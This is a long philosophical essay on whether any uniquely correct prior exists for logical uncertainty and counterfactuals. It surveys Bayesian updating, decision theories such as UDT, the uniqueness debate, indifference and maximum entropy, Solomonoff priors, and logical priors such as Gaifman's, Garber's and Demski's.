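# Is there a uniquely correct prior for logical uncertainty and counterfactuals?

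## Priors, logical uncertainty and counterfactuals: what the question asks

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree. It represents each degree of belief, or credence, as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and studies which combinations of credences are reasonable and how they should change with new evidence. A prior is the set of credences a reasoner holds before taking in the evidence under discussion. Because a Bayesian's conclusions depend on the prior as well as the evidence, philosophers have long argued over whether there is one right prior to start from. Most of that argument concerns ordinary facts, such as the colour of the next raven. The question is harder for mathematics, where the answer already follows from things the reasoner accepts, and for the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

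### Updating a prior

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces the standard theory using the 1919 eclipse, during which Arthur Eddington's expeditions tested Einstein's claim that the Sun bends light. General relativity entails the bending, which leaves three possibilities: the theory is true and light bends, the theory is false and light bends anyway, or the theory is false and light does not bend. Suppose an astronomer's credences in these are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Bayesians call this assignment coherent because it satisfies the axioms of probability: no number is negative and they sum to 1.

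Now the plates show the bending. The astronomer conditions on this evidence by setting the third possibility to zero and scaling up the other two by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. Each becomes 0.5. In general, the new credence in a hypothesis H after evidence E is the old credence in "H and E" divided by the old credence in E. Here that is 0.2 / 0.4. A colleague who thought the bending very unlikely unless Einstein was right might have started from 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. After the same evidence, this colleague's credence in the theory is 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8. Both began with the same confidence in the theory and followed the rules, but they end far apart because they had different priors for the other two possibilities.

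The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting. Someone with credence 0.75 in a statement and 0.30 in its negation will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so they spend $105 to receive $100. A set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Critics object that a person may hate betting and still hold firm opinions, and that losing money is a practical fault rather than an error of belief. Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only incoherent priors, and both astronomers' priors are coherent.

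### Doubt about a digit of pi

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation has already settled. For example, Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. Most people will give each of the ten possible digits a credence of about 1/10. The digit is not random, and mathematicians have not even proved that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run. Still, nobody appears to have the computing power to find this digit in a reasonable time, and 1/10 looks like a sensible answer.

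The standard theory does not allow a credence of 1/10 in each possible digit. Suppose the digit is 7. Then "the digit is 7" follows from the definition of pi and the axioms of arithmetic. Coherence requires credence 1 in any tautology and equal credence in equivalent statements. For a reasoner who is certain of the axioms, every theorem is equivalent to a tautology, so "the digit is 7" must have credence 1 and the nine alternatives must have credence 0. In terms of possibilities, there is none in which the digit is 4, so "the digit is 4" cannot have credence 1/10. This argument assumes that the reasoner is certain of every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience. A coherent reasoner can still doubt statements that the axioms leave open, but the axioms settle every digit of pi.

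The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Someone who gives "the digit is 4" a credence of 1/10 will pay $10 for a bet that returns $100 if the digit is 4. The digit is not 4, as a matter of arithmetic, so the bet is certain to lose $10. By this test, a reasonable guess is as irrational as the pair of credences that summed to 1.05. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory, saw that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem and judged it entirely general.

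Both coherence and conditioning fail here. Conditioning fails because people change their minds just by thinking. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entails the known drift in Mercury's orbit, which had puzzled astronomers for at least fifty years. He made no new observation, but he became more confident in the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to have been right to do so, although conditioning permits no change in confidence without new evidence.

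David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, gave a smaller case in reply to Yuan. A student has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. The student had assigned a probability of 0.1 to the formula being wrong but still passing this check. The probability that it would pass was therefore 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and conditioning on the pass raises the student's credence in the formula to 0.5 / 0.6, or about 83%. The arithmetic is the same as the astronomer's, but whether the formula passes is a matter of algebra, so an omniscient reasoner could never have assigned the 0.6. A theory of logical uncertainty has to supply a principled source for such numbers. Some guesses do seem better than others. For example, before any trial division,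 a reasonable credence that a large number N is prime is 1/ln N, which is about one in 230 for a number near 10^100.

### Learning that one acted, and supposing that one had

Ordinary speech does not distinguish between two kinds of belief about actions. A conditional belief is about what the agent would expect on learning something, such as "if I learn that I did A, then probably X". A counterfactual belief is about what an action would cause, whether or not anyone performs it, such as "if I had done A, X would have happened". An agent can hold both kinds of belief about the same action, and one can favor X while the other favors not-X.

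In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, show this with an example about an automated stock trader. The trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company whose shares it holds, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the trader perfectly finds out whether the scandal is coming. He then asks the trader for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and he predicts that the trader will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. His message explains all this without revealing which case holds.

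When the message arrives, a trader that learned it had paid could infer that there was no scandal, for a loss of $100 million, while one that learned it had refused could infer a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The trader's conditional expectation, the value it expects on learning that it takes an action, is therefore higher for paying. But paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Whatever the facts about the company, paying would leave the trader $100 million poorer, so its counterfactual expectation, the value it thinks the action would have if taken, is higher for refusing. Over the whole set-up, a trader disposed to pay receives the message 99.6% of the time and loses an average of $100.2 million, while one disposed to refuse loses an average of $0.6 million.

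### Actions that a deterministic agent will not take

If an agent is a fixed program, even beliefs conditional on its actions can be undefined. The program and its input determine a single output, so a sufficiently accurate description of the world gives every other action probability zero. Conditioning on any of those actions then means dividing by zero.

The ratio definition of conditional probability can be repaired for some conditions of probability zero. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* gives the example of a point picked at random on the Earth's surface. The chance that it lies exactly on the equator is zero, but given that it does, the chance that it is in the Western hemisphere ought to be 1/2. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi obtained such answers by taking conditional probability as basic instead of deriving it from a ratio. Their definition covers the equator, where a point could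 land, but still excludes the empty set, a condition that holds in no possibility at all. It therefore doesn't cover a program returning something other than what it returns, which is as impossible as a wrong digit of pi.

A counterlogical is a supposition that contradicts a logical or mathematical truth. An ordinary counterfactual, such as "if the match had been struck, it would have lit", describes a world that logic allows. Soares and Fallenstein use the word "counterpossible" in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, and point out that some counterlogicals make intuitive sense. For example, most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check. One can describe how encryption on the Internet would fail if P equaled NP, and the description would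 seem just as apt after a proof that P and NP differ.

Formal logic does not support that intuition. By the principle of explosion, anything follows from a contradiction. For example, a program might always choose "low" in a setting where the payoffs are 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Since it provably never chooses "medium", the statement "if it chooses medium, the payoff is 3" is provable, and so is the same statement with any other payoff. An agent that ranked its options by such proofs could rank them in any order.

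Logical uncertainty partly solves this problem. An agent that has not yet worked out its own choice can give each option some credence between 0 and 1, so it can condition on any of them. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own program would be certain of its decision before considering any option, which would leave its conditional beliefs about the other options undefined. But a well-defined conditional belief may still be wrong about an action's consequences. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if a cosmic ray hit its hardware. Conditional on taking the better action, it expects to be damaged and would pay to have itself reset, so the better action looks worse than it is.

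### Three decision theories

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action with the highest conditional expectation. This requires only a probability distribution and the ability to condition on each action. A trader following EDT pays when the researcher's message arrives.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action with the highest counterfactual expectation. In the usual formal version, the agent draws a graph of causes and effects, cuts the links leading into its action, sets the action by hand and traces the consequences. A trader following CDT refuses to pay, because no link runs from the payment to the scandal.

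Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it whatever it observes. A policy is a complete rule from observations to actions. An agent that instead decides using its current, updated probabilities is updateful, as EDT and CDT agents ordinarily are.

UDT and CDT recommend different actions in a second extortion case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer can release a virus that will cost the trader $150 million unless it pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the trader will pay. Once the virus is out, an updateful CDT trader pays because that is the smaller loss, and the blackmailer, foreseeing this, releases the virus. An updateless trader compares policies and chooses to refuse, because a blackmailer who predicts refusal never releases the virus.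 Decisions in which the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice are called Newcomblike problems.

Another component of Dai's theory brings counterlogicals back in. Suppose two identical programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A CDT agent holds fixed some probability p that its twin cooperates, compares 2p for cooperating with 2p + 1 for defecting, and defects. A UDT agent instead supposes that the program itself returns "cooperate" or "defect", which settles both moves, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Many decision theorists hold that defection is rational even here, since neither player's move causes the other's. Whoever is right, the UDT agent has to suppose first that the program returns one answer and then that it returns the other, and one of these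 suppositions is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for evaluating such suppositions that was suitable for decision theory.

### What "correct" could mean

A prior might be correct in the sense of being closest to the truth. Philosophers who work with this idea score a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, and measure how far a reasoner's credences are from those values. For mathematics, the closest prior is obviously the one that assigns credence 1 to every theorem, but it is useless because no reasoner could hold it without having done all of mathematics. A useful argument for a uniquely correct prior would set a limit on computation and a measure of distance, and show that one prior within the limit is closer to the truth than every other. For counterfactuals, there would also have to be a fact about what would have happened, so that credences could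 be compared with it. If every consequence of an impossible supposition is as good as every other, there is no such fact.

A uniquely correct prior might also be the only prior that rationality permits. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add requirements such as freedom from bias. Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive degrees of support from logical form. On Weisberg's account, Timothy Williamson rejects Carnap's method but also thinks that a question like "how likely is the theory of evolution, given our evidence?" has a definite answer, whatever anyone believes. Showing that there is a uniquely correct prior would take a set of norms, each defensible on its own, that together exclude every prior but one. Two different priors that are both beyond criticism would show that no prior is uniquely correct. Rationality in this sense is separate from accuracy. Someone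 who on a hunch gives probability 0.9 to the correct value of an unknown decimal digit is more accurate than someone who gives it 1/10, but less reasonable.

The remaining sense concerns policies. An updateless agent keeps choosing by its prior even after learning more, so it can ask which prior it would endorse for making choices, and this need not match its current beliefs. For example, an agent that has computed a digit of pi may still want to follow the policy that looked best when it gave each possible digit a credence of 1/10. The standard example of such a choice is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor asks an agent to pay after losing a coin toss, and rewards an agent that wins only if it would have paid after losing. Answering yes in this sense would require an argument that agents with different aims and starting points should all endorse the same prior. If the prior an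 agent endorses depends on what it wants, each agent may have its own correct prior, with no single prior correct for all of them.

A contributor to *approaching logical probability*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suspected that any correct definition of logical probability must depend on what the agent will do with it, because the agent's decision settles some of the logical facts in question. This remark was not a worked-out theory, but it identifies a real complication. If an agent refuses to pay because it was certain that it would refuse, its certainty was accurate. But if it had been certain that it would pay, that certainty might have proved just as accurate, and then accuracy would give no reason to prefer one over the other.

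## Whether evidence alone fixes one rational prior

The two astronomers of 1919 saw the same photographic plates and ended up with credences of 0.5 and 0.8 in Einstein's theory. According to the uniqueness thesis, a body of evidence permits exactly one set of credences, so if the thesis is true, at least one of them was irrational. Permissivism is the opposing view that at least some bodies of evidence permit more than one. For a Bayesian, the dispute is about priors, because both astronomers conditioned correctly on the same evidence, and if both priors were rational, both conclusions were too.

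Permissivists still accept some limits on which credences are rational. Horowitz points out in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that many of them think evidence that entails a statement demands credence 1 in it, and that someone who knows a coin is fair should have credence 1/2 in heads. The first rule is problematic for a remote digit of pi, but the debate over uniqueness has mostly concerned ordinary facts, where the evidence leaves the answer open.

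### Disagreement on shared evidence

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Paleontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it would be surprising if all but one camp were irrational. A defender of uniqueness can reply with Alvin Goldman's point that two people rarely share all their evidence, because each has a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield doubts that this explains the paleontologists' disagreement, because they get their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If unrelated experience, such as knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, counted as evidence about dinosaurs, a philosopher with more of it might be better informed about dinosaurs than a paleontologist.

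She also asks what credence a person should have that there are more than three hundred elephants. If uniqueness is true, the answer is one exact real number. General principles such as "infer to the best explanation" do not determine that number, so a defender of uniqueness has to accept as a brute fact that it is the correct one.

Carnap's attempt to derive degrees of support from logical form ran into this difficulty. In the system he published in 1952, a reasoner who has seen n ravens, all black, has credence (n + λ/2) / (n + λ) that the next one is black, if black and not-black are the only categories. Carnap left the choice of λ open, and a larger λ means the reasoner learns more slowly. After ten black ravens, the credence is about 0.92 if λ is 2 and 0.75 if λ is 10.

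*A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that permissivists must also explain why a given case is permissive and how permissive it is. If the plates permitted both 0.5 and 0.8, a permissivist would have to say whether they also permitted 0.95. An exact boundary would be as hard to justify as an exact credence. This weakens the elephant argument, although a permissivist could reply that the boundary is vague.

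### White's argument from arbitrariness

Roger White attacked permissivism in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). One of his arguments runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some evidence permits a person to believe P and also permits her to believe not-P.
2. If both beliefs are rational, weighing the evidence is no more likely to lead her to the truth than swallowing one of two pills at random, where one pill causes belief in P and the other causes belief in not-P.
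3. Weighing the evidence is more likely to lead her to the truth than swallowing a random pill.
4. Therefore, no evidence permits both beliefs.

Ye (2019) sets out a related argument that permissivism is unstable. A person who learns that the opposite belief is equally rational can keep her own only for reasons such as habit or a coin toss. Those are bad reasons for believing anything, so she should suspend judgment. That would make suspending judgment the only rational response, so the case would not be permissive.

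Schoenfield rejects the second premise. In her version of permissivism, each person has epistemic standards, which for a Bayesian are a prior and its conditional probabilities. Holding a standard partly means expecting it to lead to the truth. A pill that changed a person's belief but not their standards might leave them with a belief that conflicts with those standards. A pill that also changed their standards would give them new ones that they do not now expect to be as good a guide to the truth as their current ones. Either way, they have a reason to refuse the pill and look at the evidence, even if they think someone with other standards could be just as rational.

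Schoenfield admits that a permissivist has no reason to trust her own standards over others that is independent of those standards. But a believer in uniqueness who claims to have the one rational standard cannot support it independently either. This seems right about people who already have a prior. It helps less with choosing a first prior, because someone who has yet to settle on one has no standards by which to prefer one to another.

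Thomas Kelly's *Evidence Can Be Permissive* (2014) replies to White. Kelly's suggestion starts from William James's remark that believers have two conflicting goals, to believe truths and to avoid errors. As Horowitz describes it, two people with the same evidence about an election might have credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that the Democrat will win, because the second is more anxious to avoid error. Each could regard the other's credence as reasonable given the other's goals. Neither credence would be arbitrary, since the goals would explain the difference. Kelly calls this a plausible route to permissivism but does not fully endorse it.

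Horowitz argues that the route fails for credences if goals take the form most accuracy theorists give them. These theorists measure accuracy with strictly proper scoring rules, under which anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score better than any alternative. Under one such rule, the penalty is the square of the credence's distance from the truth. Someone whose credence is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for keeping it, and 0.22 for moving to 0.6. Under a logarithmic rule, the penalty for confident errors is far more severe, but staying at 0.7 still has the lowest expected penalty. Someone who comes to care more about error can therefore adopt a different rule and still keep the same credence.

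The goals may still matter earlier, before a person has any credences from which to calculate an expectation. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (Pettigrew 2020) proposes choosing a prior by putting fixed weights on how accurate it would be in the best case, the second-best case and so on down to the worst. For a single statement and the squared penalty, a person who puts a weight of 0.7 on the better case and 0.3 on the worse gets the lowest weighted penalty at two credences, 0.7 and 0.3. If she puts at least half the weight on the worse case, the penalty is lowest at 0.5. A cautious person must therefore have a credence of 0.5, while a bolder one has two permissible priors and no reason to prefer either. White's objection applies to the bolder person, since she might as well let a pill choose between them.

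White's critics also object that he has at best shown that the same evidence can't make two different views both rational for one person. Different people, they say, might still rationally differ. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) attribute this objection to Kelly, Schoenfield and Meacham in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*. Dogramaci and Horowitz reply that people praise and criticize one another's reasoning because this brings everyone to reason alike, so that each can rely on others' conclusions as if they were her own. The practice would make little sense if rational people could reason differently. But people can rely on each other's testimony as long as all rational methods are reliable, and reliable methods may still give slightly different probabilities.

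### Indifference and the cube factory

If there is one rational prior, there should be a way to find it. The oldest proposal is the principle of indifference, under which a reasoner who is equally ignorant about several possibilities should give them equal probability, such as 1/10 for each value of an unknown digit. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2024) describes the principle as a heuristic that has a history of apparent paradoxes and cannot be stated rigorously in ordinary probability theory. He builds a more expressive logic in which to state it.

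The best-known paradox comes from Bas van Fraassen, who imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm and asked how likely the next cube is to have a side of at most 1 cm. If every side length from 0 to 2 cm is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But a cube that size has faces of at most 1 square cm, out of a possible 4, so if every face area is equally likely, the answer is 1/4. Its volume is at most 1 cubic cm, out of a possible 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the answer is 1/8. The question is the same in each case, and a person who knows nothing else about the factory is equally ignorant about side, area and volume.

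The problem also arises without continuous quantities. Someone who knows nothing about the color of a book might assign probability 1/2 to its being red if she divides the possibilities into red and not red, but 1/3 if she divides them into red, blue and neither. White has defended a version of the indifference principle, which would fit his views on uniqueness. Meacham (2013) argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that this defense and White's arguments against permissivism both fail.

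### Symmetry and maximum entropy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought the paradoxes came from applying indifference to the wrong things. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) explains that Jaynes saw probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information, so two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Jaynes therefore asked which changes to a problem leave the information the same, and required the prior to stay the same under those changes.

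Suppose that nothing in the cube problem depends on the unit of length. Then the prior should have the same form in inches as in centimeters, so the range from 0.5 to 1 cm must get as much probability as the range from 1 to 2 cm. The only density that keeps its form under any change of unit is proportional to 1/L, where L is the side length. It gives the same answer for side, area and volume, so the three descriptions no longer conflict.

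This prior gives no answer, because it assigns the same probability to every halving of the side, and there are infinitely many halvings between 2 cm and zero, so the total is infinite. Setting a minimum size would fix this, but the answer would then depend on the minimum chosen. With a smallest side of 0.5 cm it is 1/2, and with 0.25 cm it is 2/3. The maximum of 2 cm also picks out a particular length, so it is doubtful that the original problem had the symmetry.

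Jaynes had more success with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. Three ways of drawing the chord give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes required an answer that did not depend on the circle's size or exact position, since the problem doesn't specify them, and derived 1/2. He and a colleague then threw straws onto a circle drawn on the floor, and the results agreed. But someone who draws chords by picking two independent random points on the rim will get 1/3. Jaynes's symmetry fits the straw-throwing procedure, and knowing that chords are drawn that way is information about the world.

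For finite sets of possibilities, Jaynes recommended the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit the known facts. Entropy is minus the sum of p ln p over the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. It is greatest when all the probabilities are equal, so the method reduces to indifference when nothing is known. If a three-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3 and its average is known to be 2.5, many distributions fit, but the one with the greatest entropy gives 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616.

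The method can conflict with conditioning, as Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued in *Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory* (1971). The same die illustrates their argument. Before a reasoner learns the average roll, the method gives each side 1/3. After she learns it, the middle side stays at 1/3 if the average roll is 2 and gets less than 1/3 otherwise. A coherent reasoner's current credence must equal the average of the credences she might have after learning, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can therefore start at 1/3 only if she is already certain that the average roll is 2, which she was supposed not to know. Defenders reply that the average roll is a constraint on the probabilities and not an event that she can condition on. Even if this is right, the method still needs someone to list the possibilities, and the list affects the result.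 With no other information, red gets 1/2 if the list is red and not red, but 1/3 if it is red, blue and neither.

### When evidence overwhelms the prior

Even if no principle picks out one prior, the choice may do little harm. Suppose that a coin's bias toward heads is either 0.7 or 0.3. One person starts with a probability of 0.9 that the bias is 0.7, and another starts with 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.7 by 7/3, and each tail multiplies them by 3/7. After eight more heads than tails, the odds have grown by a factor of about 879, which raises the first person's probability to about 0.9999 and the second's to 0.990. If the bias is 0.7, reaching that lead takes about twenty tosses on average. Philosophers say that the priors wash out in such cases.

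This has limits even in so simple a case. The first person's odds remain 81 times the second's, however many tosses they see. Someone who had started with odds of 879 to 1 against a bias of 0.7 would only just have reached a probability of 1/2 for it. After any finite amount of evidence, almost any conclusion that the evidence has not strictly ruled out can still be reached from some coherent prior.

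The truth also has to be among the possibilities the two people consider. If the coin is fair, the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often, and each time they are, the two people's probabilities return to 0.9 and 0.1.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the most general result of this kind in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Suppose that Ann and Bob watch the same endless sequence, and that Bob gives positive probability to every event to which Ann gives positive probability. Then Ann is certain that their forecasts of the sequence's entire future will become arbitrarily close. For Bob to be certain of this too, the condition must also hold in the other direction, which means that they give probability zero to exactly the same events. These events include ones that no finite sequence could settle, such as heads coming up forever.

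Two famous priors violate the condition. Pierre-Simon Laplace's prior, in an example that Costa works through, gives equal weight to every long-run frequency of sunrises between 0 and 1. After n sunrises without a failure, it gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to a sunrise tomorrow but zero to the Sun's rising forever. Harold Jeffreys proposed putting half the prior on a frequency of exactly 1 and spreading the rest evenly. After the same n sunrises, his prior gives probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) to the Sun's rising forever.

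As the sunrises accumulate, someone with Laplace's prior and someone with Jeffreys's will nearly agree about whether the sun will rise tomorrow but completely disagree about the law that it always rises. Under Laplace's prior, they are certain to agree eventually, because the sun is certain to fail to rise one day, which would refute the law. Jeffreys's prior gives at least an even chance that they will never agree. Costa concludes that Jeffreys's choice of where to put the extra weight is arbitrary and that no data could determine it.

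### Solomonoff's prior

The condition in the Blackwell-Dubins theorem suggests using a prior that leaves out as little as possible. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that covers every pattern a computer could produce. In his setup, a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, reads random bits from a fair coin. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the machine's output begins with it. A particular L-bit program comes up with probability 2^-L, so a 10-bit program is about a million times as likely as a 30-bit one. Sequences with short programs therefore get most of the probability, which makes the old preference for simple explanations precise. The prior is an ideal, because no program can compute it exactly.

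The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If a 100-bit translator lets one machine run another's programs, the first machine's prior gives each sequence at least 2^-100 of the probability that the second's does. In the long run this factor matters little, because it adds only a limited amount of prediction error over an infinite sequence. But 2^100 is about 10^30, and in the short run a factor that large can outweigh any evidence a person will ever see. For any sequence, however bizarre, one can also design a universal machine that produces it from a program of only a few bits.

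Requiring the universal machine to be simple is circular, because the machine is supposed to define simplicity. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller (2010) tried to escape this circle by letting universal machines emulate one another at random, so that machines that are hard to emulate would receive little weight. He proved that this process has no stationary distribution on the set of all universal machines.

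The choice of machine matters more for agents than for predictors, because an agent's actions affect what data it receives, while a predictor's expectations don't. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that gives every computable environment a Solomonoff-style weight and maximizes its expected reward. For any computable policy, they constructed a prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as AIXI expects more than some small reward from doing so. They called such priors dogmatic.

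The construction uses a prior that makes the agent expect a penalty for trying other actions. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, and doing nothing earns 0.1. A dogmatic prior might put 0.99 of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. Any other action then has an expected reward of at most 0.01 per step, so the agent does nothing. It observes exactly what it would observe in a harmless world, so the 0.99 never falls. If the world is in fact harmless and other actions would earn 1 per step, the agent never finds out that its policy is bad.

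This is consistent with the results about merging, because the agent may correctly predict everything it will ever observe. It is wrong only about what would happen if it acted otherwise, and it never collects evidence about that. It also cannot safely experiment, because under its own prior every other action is probably a trap, meaning that it does irreversible harm. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is optimal only relative to a choice of machine. Solomonoff's prior therefore comes closest to being a universal starting point when the reasoner only observes.

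### Imprecise credences

A reasoner who finds no grounds for choosing one prior might decline to choose. Weisberg, writing in Toronto in February, put the probability of snow the next day at more than 0.05 and no more than 0.5, and could give no reason for a sharper figure. A set of probability functions then represents the reasoner's beliefs, and she conditions every function in the set on new evidence. For example, if her credences that a coin's bias is 0.7 initially range from 0.1 to 0.9, they will range from 0.990 to 0.9999 after she sees eight more heads than tails.

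Imprecision also gives defenders of uniqueness another way to explain reasonable disagreement. As *A New Argument for Uniqueness* notes, they can hold that the evidence supports only one attitude, an imprecise one that includes the different credences of the people who disagree. On this view, the astronomers' only mistake was to have more precise credences than their evidence allowed.

But the range needs endpoints, and 0.05 seems no easier to justify than a single credence. The widest range, which includes every credence strictly between 0 and 1 that the coin's bias is 0.7, will still include all of them after eight more heads than tails, or eight thousand more. A person who starts with that range never learns anything about the bias from tossing the coin. To avoid this, she has to exclude some priors that the evidence did not rule out, and imprecise credences were meant to make that unnecessary.

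In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga raises a practical objection. Suppose someone whose range runs from 0.1 to 0.9 is offered two bets in a row. On the first, she loses $10 if the coin's bias is 0.7 and wins $15 if it is not. On the second, she wins $15 if the bias is 0.7 and loses $10 if it is not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with a precise credence will take at least one, because the first is favorable below 0.6 and the second is favorable above 0.4. But each bet is favorable at some credences in her range and unfavorable at others, so a permissive rule allows her to refuse both and give up a certain $5.

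A defender of imprecise credences can reply that the agent should choose a plan for the two bets together. Taking both has a higher expected value than taking neither under every probability function in her set, so no acceptable plan refuses both. Elga objects that if she refused the first bet, she would have to accept the second, while someone with the same credences who was offered only the second could refuse it. Yet the first bet no longer affects what the second one pays.

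## Priors over mathematical statements

Jaynes and Solomonoff sought a prior for learning from observation. A prior for mathematics must instead assign probabilities to sentences whose logical relations the reasoner may not have worked out. Logicians began with the easier case of a reasoner who has worked out all these relations.

### Coherence and models

In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman studied probabilities over the sentences of a formal language. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with their consequences, and a model of the theory is a structure in which all the axioms are true. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are a model of PA, but PA also has non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute is true in some models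 and false in others.

Yuan states a theorem that he credits to Gaifman. An assignment of probabilities that gives every axiom of a theory probability 1 is coherent exactly when some probability distribution over the theory's models makes each sentence's probability equal to its chance of being true in a randomly drawn model. For example, PA cannot prove the sentence "PA is consistent" if PA is consistent. A reasoner who puts half her probability on models where the sentence is true and half on models where it is false has a credence of 1/2 in it. If she later becomes convinced that PA is consistent, she conditions by dropping the models where the sentence is false.

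The theorem lets a coherent reasoner distribute her weight over the models however she likes, so it doesn't single out one prior. But she must be certain of every provable sentence, including the one that gives the 10^100th digit of pi, because provable sentences are true in every model. Her uncertainty about arithmetic is therefore about which structure the axioms describe, whereas a person wondering about a digit of pi is uncertain about what follows from the axioms.

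### Hacking and Garber

Ian Hacking's remedy, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), was to replace logical possibility in the axioms of probability with what is possible as far as the person knows. Someone can know P and know that P implies Q without having put the two together, so she need not know everything that follows from what she knows. She is required to give credence 1 only to truths she knows, and her credence in "A or B" must equal the sum of her credences in A and B only if she knows that A and B exclude each other. The bet on "the digit is 4" is then no longer a sign of irrationality, since she did not know that she would lose. When she calculates the digit, she can condition on the result as she would on an observation.

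Daniel Garber made a more definite proposal in 1983, with cases like Einstein's in mind. His reasoner still recognizes everything that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". But Garber treated each claim of the form "A entails B" as a new basic sentence, whose truth the reasoner cannot see by inspection. The only rule connecting these sentences to the rest is that anyone certain of A and of "A entails B" must be certain of B. Garber proved that a reasoner can meet these requirements and still have credences strictly between 0 and 1 in entailments she has not worked out.

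Suppose an astronomer in 1915 is certain of the drift in Mercury's orbit. He has credence 0.3 in general relativity and 0.4 that the theory entails the drift. If his credence that both are true is 0.2, learning of the entailment raises his credence in the theory to 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. If his credence that both are true is 0.08, the same discovery lowers it to 0.2. Garber's rules permit both priors, so they allow for Einstein gaining confidence in the theory by deriving the drift from it, but they don't imply that he was right to.

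Relaxing logical omniscience makes a uniquely correct prior harder to defend, because it allows many credences in a theorem instead of only one. If only one of them is correct, something other than coherence has to determine which.

### Demski's random theories

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) constructs a specific prior, in the spirit of Solomonoff's but with sentences in place of programs. The procedure has three steps:

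1. Draw a sentence at random by choosing each of its symbols with a fixed probability. Every sentence has some chance of coming up, and short ones tend to come up more often than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with all those kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Go back to the first step, and continue forever.

The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the procedure eventually keeps it. A provable sentence never contradicts the sentences already kept, so the procedure is certain to draw and keep it eventually, and its probability is 1. A refutable sentence has probability 0. For any other sentence, the procedure eventually keeps either the sentence or its negation and never both, so the two probabilities sum to 1. The prior is therefore coherent.

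The prior also depends on the language. Suppose A and not-A are the only candidates and are equally likely to come up. Whichever comes first excludes the other, so A has probability 1/2. Now add "A and B" as a third, equally likely candidate. If it comes first, it excludes not-A, and A is then certain to be accepted. A is now accepted in two of the three cases, so its probability is 2/3. The probability rose because the language gained another sentence that implies A, even though no one learned anything about A.

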